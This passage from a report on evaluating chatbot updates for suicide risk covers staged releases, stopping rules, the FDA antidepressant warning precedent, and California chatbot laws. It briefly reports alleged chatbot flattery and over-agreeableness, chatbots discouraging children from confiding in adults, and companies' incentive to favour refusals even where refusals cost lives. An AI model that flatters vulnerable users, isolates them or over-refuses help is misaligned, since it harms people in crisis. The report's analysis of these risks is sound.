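The CDC protects privacy by hiding a county's yearly suicide count when it is between 1 and 9, so the main analysis covered only the 425 counties with at least ten suicides every year. Du and Renault got a similar result when they filled in the missing counts, but they had to use averages or random numbers. A study of AI use would need the restricted records to include small counties properly. It would also need companies to publish how many people use their chatbots in each place.

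Facebook opened to one college after another between 2004 and 2006, and Johnson and Persico found that this had no significant effect on suicides. But they had to average across whole counties, and suicide is rare among people of college age, so they could have missed a small effect on students.

### Guarding against false findings

*Placebo dates* test whether a method finds effects when nothing happened. Researchers repeat the analysis as if the update had taken place in each of, say, 60 earlier months. If 12 of those months show a change at least as large as the one after the real update, the result is unremarkable. Ha and Yang used this kind of test in their study of celebrity suicides in South Korea.

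*Placebo outcomes* are outcomes that the update should not affect, such as cancer deaths in the 988 study. If they change too, something may be wrong with the death records or population figures. But finding no change is only mildly reassuring, because a recession or a celebrity's suicide could change the number of suicides without affecting cancer deaths.

Comparing suicides among frequent chatbot users with those among people who rarely use chatbots would be a stricter test, since recessions and news stories can affect both groups. The comparison would still be imperfect because people over 75 may respond differently to a recession than people in their twenties, and the older group may start using chatbots more.

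Researchers should also publish their analysis plan before they see the data on deaths. Someone who tests six updates in five age groups and both sexes has 60 results to choose from. Even if no update had any effect, about three of those results would be statistically significant by chance, and reporting only those three would be misleading.

The plan should name the update, the dates on which it reached users, the age groups and the main outcome. It should also say how the researchers will model the earlier trend, which Bridge and Romer disagreed about when they studied *13 Reasons Why*. It should state the minimum detectable effect, so that if the study is too small, readers do not take its finding no effect as evidence that the update was harmless.

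## Releasing a change, monitoring it and deciding when to act

National death statistics could take more than three years to show a 1% change in suicides. A developer that changes how its model responds when users talk about suicide therefore has to judge the effect from evidence that is weaker but available sooner. The quality of that evidence depends largely on how the developer releases the change.

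### A procedure for releasing a change

A careful release has seven steps:

1. Write down what will change, whom it should help, how large the benefit should be and what harm would look like.
2. Run the old and new versions through the same tests before any user meets the new one.
3. Give the new version to a random 1% of users who disclose suicidal thoughts, then to 10%, then to 50%.
4. Watch indicators that respond within days or weeks.
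5. Fix the rules for stopping before the first stage begins.
6. Keep a secure record of who received which version, so that researchers can later link it to hospital and death records.
7. Publish the plan, the dates and the results, even if they show no effect.

A developer should predict a change's effect specifically enough that the prediction could turn out wrong. For example, they might predict that asking users what worries them about calling a crisis line, instead of repeating the number, will raise the share who contact someone within a week from 10% to 11% without increasing suicidal thoughts.

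The first stage limits the damage from serious faults. At OpenAI's estimated rate, about 1.35 million people a week show suicidal plans or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If a fault gave one in 1,000 of them a dangerous reply, releasing the change to 1% of users would expose about 14 people a week instead of 1,350. The later stages include enough people to reveal smaller effects. After the full release, the developer could keep a random 5% of users on the old version for some months to detect effects that take time to appear, as long as nobody has good reason to think that version is worse.

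Clinicians can grade a random sample of real replies within days, while answers to a follow-up question take a week or more. Any single indicator can be misleading, as in a trial, so the developer needs several.

### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose a developer takes 40,000 users who disclose suicidal thoughts and randomly assigns half to the old style and half to the new one. It counts a serious event when, within 14 days, a user tells the chatbot about a suicide attempt or says they are about to make one. Clinicians who do not know the user's group confirm each event.

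If 1% of users have such an event under the old style and the new style is equally safe, each group would have about 200 events. The difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of about 20 by chance alone. If the new style raised the risk by 20%, its group would have about 240 events. The developer has to decide in advance how large a difference would lead it to stop the release.

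| Users per group | Stop if the new style has at least | Chance of stopping a harmless change | Chance of missing a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20 more events | 16% | 16% |
| 20,000 | 33 more events | 5% | 36% |
| 20,000 | 46 more events | 1% | 60% |
| 80,000 | 93 more events | 1% | 5% |

With a fixed number of users, reducing false alarms means missing more harms. Only a larger trial reduces both errors. The usual scientific standard of a 5% false-alarm rate would miss more than a third of these harmful changes. A false alarm delays a change by only a few weeks, so the first rule is probably better for an early stage. Even that rule would miss a 5% rise about two times in three, so passing it does not show that a style is safe.

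Checking the results repeatedly also causes false alarms. If the developer checked ten times as the data came in and used a 5% threshold each time, it would stop a harmless change about 17% of the time. Trial statisticians avoid this by setting a stricter threshold for each check, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

Stopping the release at the first death would be a poor rule. If these users die by suicide at a yearly rate of 100 per 100,000, a group of 20,000 has a better than even chance of at least one death in two weeks, even if the chatbot has no effect. Each death should still prompt a review of the conversation, and if the model repeats a dangerous reply when tested, the release should stop at once.

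Users may be more likely to report a suicide attempt if they trust the AI's style, so the developer should also ask both groups the same follow-up question and compare how many people in each group answer it.

### The cost of waiting for proof

If a new style raised US suicides by 1%, about 1,500 more people would die in the three years researchers would need to detect the rise. A company that keeps the style until death statistics prove harm has decided to accept that risk. It also accepts that risk if it withholds a better style. If the better style would prevent 490 deaths a year, withholding it for three years would also lead to about 1,500 more deaths.

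Keeping a new style or going back to the old one could each lead to more deaths, so the developer has to weigh how likely each outcome is and how large it would be. Suppose the early results suggest a 30% chance that the new style adds 490 deaths a year and a 70% chance that it prevents 100. The expected effect is 77 more deaths a year (147 added minus 70 prevented). The developer should therefore go back to the old style, even though the new one probably prevents deaths.

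A short pause is often the best response to an unclear warning. If the new style would prevent 490 deaths a year, a three-week pause would lead to about 28 more deaths, as would releasing an equally harmful style three weeks too early. A pause is worthwhile only if the developer uses it to learn something, for example by having clinicians read the conversations behind the extra events.

A family can sue a company over a dangerous reply, but nobody can identify the person whom a more helpful reply would have saved. This may give companies a reason to prefer refusals, even if refusals lead to more deaths.

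### The warning on antidepressants

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) faced a similar decision in 2004. It had combined the results of 24 short antidepressant trials in more than 4,400 children and adolescents. Suicidal thoughts or behavior appeared in about 4% of those who took the drugs and 2% of those who took a placebo. Nobody in the trials died by suicide. In October the FDA ordered a boxed warning, its strongest kind, and in 2007 it extended the warning to young adults up to age 24.

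The FDA's antidepressant warnings were meant to make doctors weigh the risks and watch young patients closely, especially in the first weeks of treatment. They were not meant to end treatment, but many young people stopped getting the drugs. In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage*, Lu and colleagues (2014) studied 11 US health plans with an interrupted time series. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents and 24% below it among young adults.

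The effect on suicide is disputed. Lu and colleagues used poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a stand-in for suicide attempts. They found that these poisonings were 22% above trend among adolescents and 34% above trend among young adults, but found no change in suicide deaths. Barber, Azrael and Miller replied that such poisonings are a poor measure of attempts and that other national data showed no increase. Gibbons and colleagues (2007) linked falling prescriptions to a 14% rise in youth suicide from 2003 to 2004, but critics pointed out that most of the US fall in prescriptions came after that rise.

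*Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Soumerai and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the stronger studies and concluded that the warnings had reduced care and that poisonings and suicide deaths had increased. A large effect on deaths seems unlikely, because the US suicide rate at ages 10 to 24 was about the same in 2007 as in 2000. A smaller effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

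An alarming public warning about chatbots, or a rule that made them refuse to discuss suicide, could also drive people away from help. The FDA's warning reached the whole country at once and left no comparison group, which is largely why researchers still disagree about its effects. A company can avoid that problem by releasing a change in stages.

### What developers do now

Developers already use several safeguards beyond the model's own replies, but none appears to have published data on whether these made users safer.

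| Safeguard | Example | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routing to a safer model | OpenAI moves sensitive conversations to models that handle them better | Test scores for replies |
| Crisis banner | Anthropic's classifier detects talk of suicide and shows crisis resources | No user outcomes |
| Parental alerts | OpenAI can notify a linked parent when it detects signs of acute distress | No user outcomes |
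| Trusted contact | ChatGPT users can choose someone for OpenAI to alert | No user outcomes |
| Outside experts | OpenAI has a council on well-being, and Anthropic works with IASP | No user outcomes |

As of February 2026, no company was known to refer self-harm cases to the police or connect users directly to a human helper, according to Saltz and Leibowicz. At a workshop they helped organize, AI companies, clinicians and people who had experienced suicidal crises broadly agreed that it was not enough for companies to measure their systems against their own standards.

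A company could test the trusted-contact feature without denying it to anyone. It could invite a random half of users to choose a contact and leave the feature in the settings menu for the rest, then compare everyone it invited with everyone it did not. Comparing people who chose a contact with people who did not would be misleading, because people who have someone to name are probably already at lower risk.

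The company could publish how many alerts it sent, how many were mistaken and how often the contact reached the user. It should also report whether users stopped confiding in the chatbot after an alert, since an alert that helps once might discourage the user from disclosing again.

### What outsiders can ask for

Researchers need data that only the companies have. The most useful would be the date each version reached users, the number of users by region and age, and results from randomized releases. In *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports that Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's chatbot law, says the disclosures it requires will offer a chance to learn but wants more data from the companies. The Human Line Project has the largest collection of chat logs outside the companies, with almost 450 stories.

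In *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026) call for independent trials of widely used chatbots. They suggest that companies could pay into an independent fund so that researchers don't depend on the company whose product they test.

Bockting and colleagues also want a public register where health professionals, users and relatives can report harm, like those for drug side effects. In the US, a drug maker must report a serious and unexpected side effect to the FDA within 15 days of learning of it. A similar rule for chatbots could cover suicides, suicide attempts and confirmed dangerous replies, and each report would need to include the model version and the date.

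Drug regulators look for unusual patterns in such reports. Suppose that 5% of the reports about one chatbot describe it encouraging secrecy, compared with 2% of the reports about all other chatbots. That ratio of 2.5 would be a reason to read the logs and run tests, but it would not show that the chatbot is 2.5 times as dangerous, because reported cases are not a random sample. A register could still reveal a new kind of failure within weeks.

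Death investigators could routinely ask whether the person talked to an AI about suicide in the months before they died, and how the person answering knows. They should accept "unknown" as an answer and ask the same about friends, clinicians and web searches. If they asked only about AI, chatbots would seem unusually common in these deaths. The answers would help estimate the exposure share, but a "yes" would not mean the chatbot contributed to the death.

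### The law in December 2026

California's SB 243 (text in LegiScan's *Companion chatbots*, 2025) has required crisis referrals since January 2026. An operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and the protocol must include these referrals. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

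From July 1, 2027, operators must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report with the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and a description of their protocols. The office will publish data from these reports. The law does not require operators to report how many people received referrals, whether anyone called or what happened to those people. If referrals doubled, the cause could be more users, a more sensitive detector, repeated notices to the same people or more distress. The reports may include only the items the law lists, so companies would have to publish any data on outcomes elsewhere.

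A second California law, SB 1119, takes effect on January 1, 2027, with most of its duties starting that July. It is called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, write that it will probably cover some general-purpose chatbots as well as companion apps. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), has several rules that bear on response styles and updates for operators that allow children:

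- They must assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot.
- They must take reasonable measures to stop it from discouraging a child from telling a suitable adult about safety concerns, flattering a child excessively or encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support.
- If they find a credible and imminent threat of suicide, they must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line.
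- If they know that a child died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, they must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm, but the law's text lets companies provide a connection to a crisis line instead. OpenAI supported the law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a coalition of trade associations opposed the bill unless lawmakers eased what it called overly prescriptive duties, and another group said the bill would burden startups.

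The risk assessment happens before release, so it can catch faults that show up in tests but not effects that appear only once people use the chatbot. The law also requires independent audits, the first by 2029 for existing chatbots. Operators with yearly revenue below $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. The public will be able to report incidents to the operator from July 2027 and to the attorney general by January 2028. Operators themselves do not have to report deaths to the state.

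New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and Washington and Oregon passed disclosure laws in 2026. Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee have banned AI systems designed for mental health treatment, but Mills Rodrigo notes that these bans do not cover general chatbots such as ChatGPT. The bans could therefore remove specialized tools while leaving the most widely used chatbots in place.

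On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their state courts. They allege that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable, misled consumers about its safety and failed to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Florida had sued in June. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that British Columbia sued in September, and that OpenAI points to its parental controls, break reminders and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers introduced in August.

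The courts have not yet decided whether the states' allegations are true. The states want penalties and court orders requiring OpenAI to change how ChatGPT works. Such an order could change the response style for millions of people on a single day, as the FDA's warning changed prescribing. A court that orders a change with uncertain effects could require OpenAI to introduce it in randomized stages and publish the results.

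### Privacy objections and replies

Users may stop confiding suicidal thoughts in a chatbot if they learn that a company studies these conversations or may alert someone. Saltz and Leibowicz note that users who disclose such thoughts expect privacy. Some already avoid crisis lines for fear of what would follow. In the US, chatbot conversations generally lack the legal protections that cover medical records.

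Monitoring a release can use very little personal data, because the stopping rule requires only the number of users and events in each group. For research, participants at the workshop proposed that a trusted third party hold sensitive conversations, so that no AI company controlled access. Both that third party and any agency that matched users to death records would need strong legal protection. Bockting and colleagues would go further and have individuals own their data.

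Alerts raise a harder problem because they reveal a secret to a particular person, such as a parent, who may be the source of the danger. Adam's Law requires notifying a parent only if doing so does not risk serious harm to the child, and the child must be told that the parent is being notified. But a company often cannot know what happens at home, so connecting the child to a crisis line may be safer. Letting users choose a trusted contact in advance avoids much of this problem.

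To protect children, an operator also has to find out which users are children. Eichen and Leong explain that apps will receive an age bracket from the phone's operating system, but people who open a chatbot in a web browser may have to show identification or have their age estimated from their face. Someone who wants to discuss suicide anonymously might leave when asked to do this. An operator can avoid the check by giving every user the protections meant for children, but adults would then face the same default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, including during a crisis.
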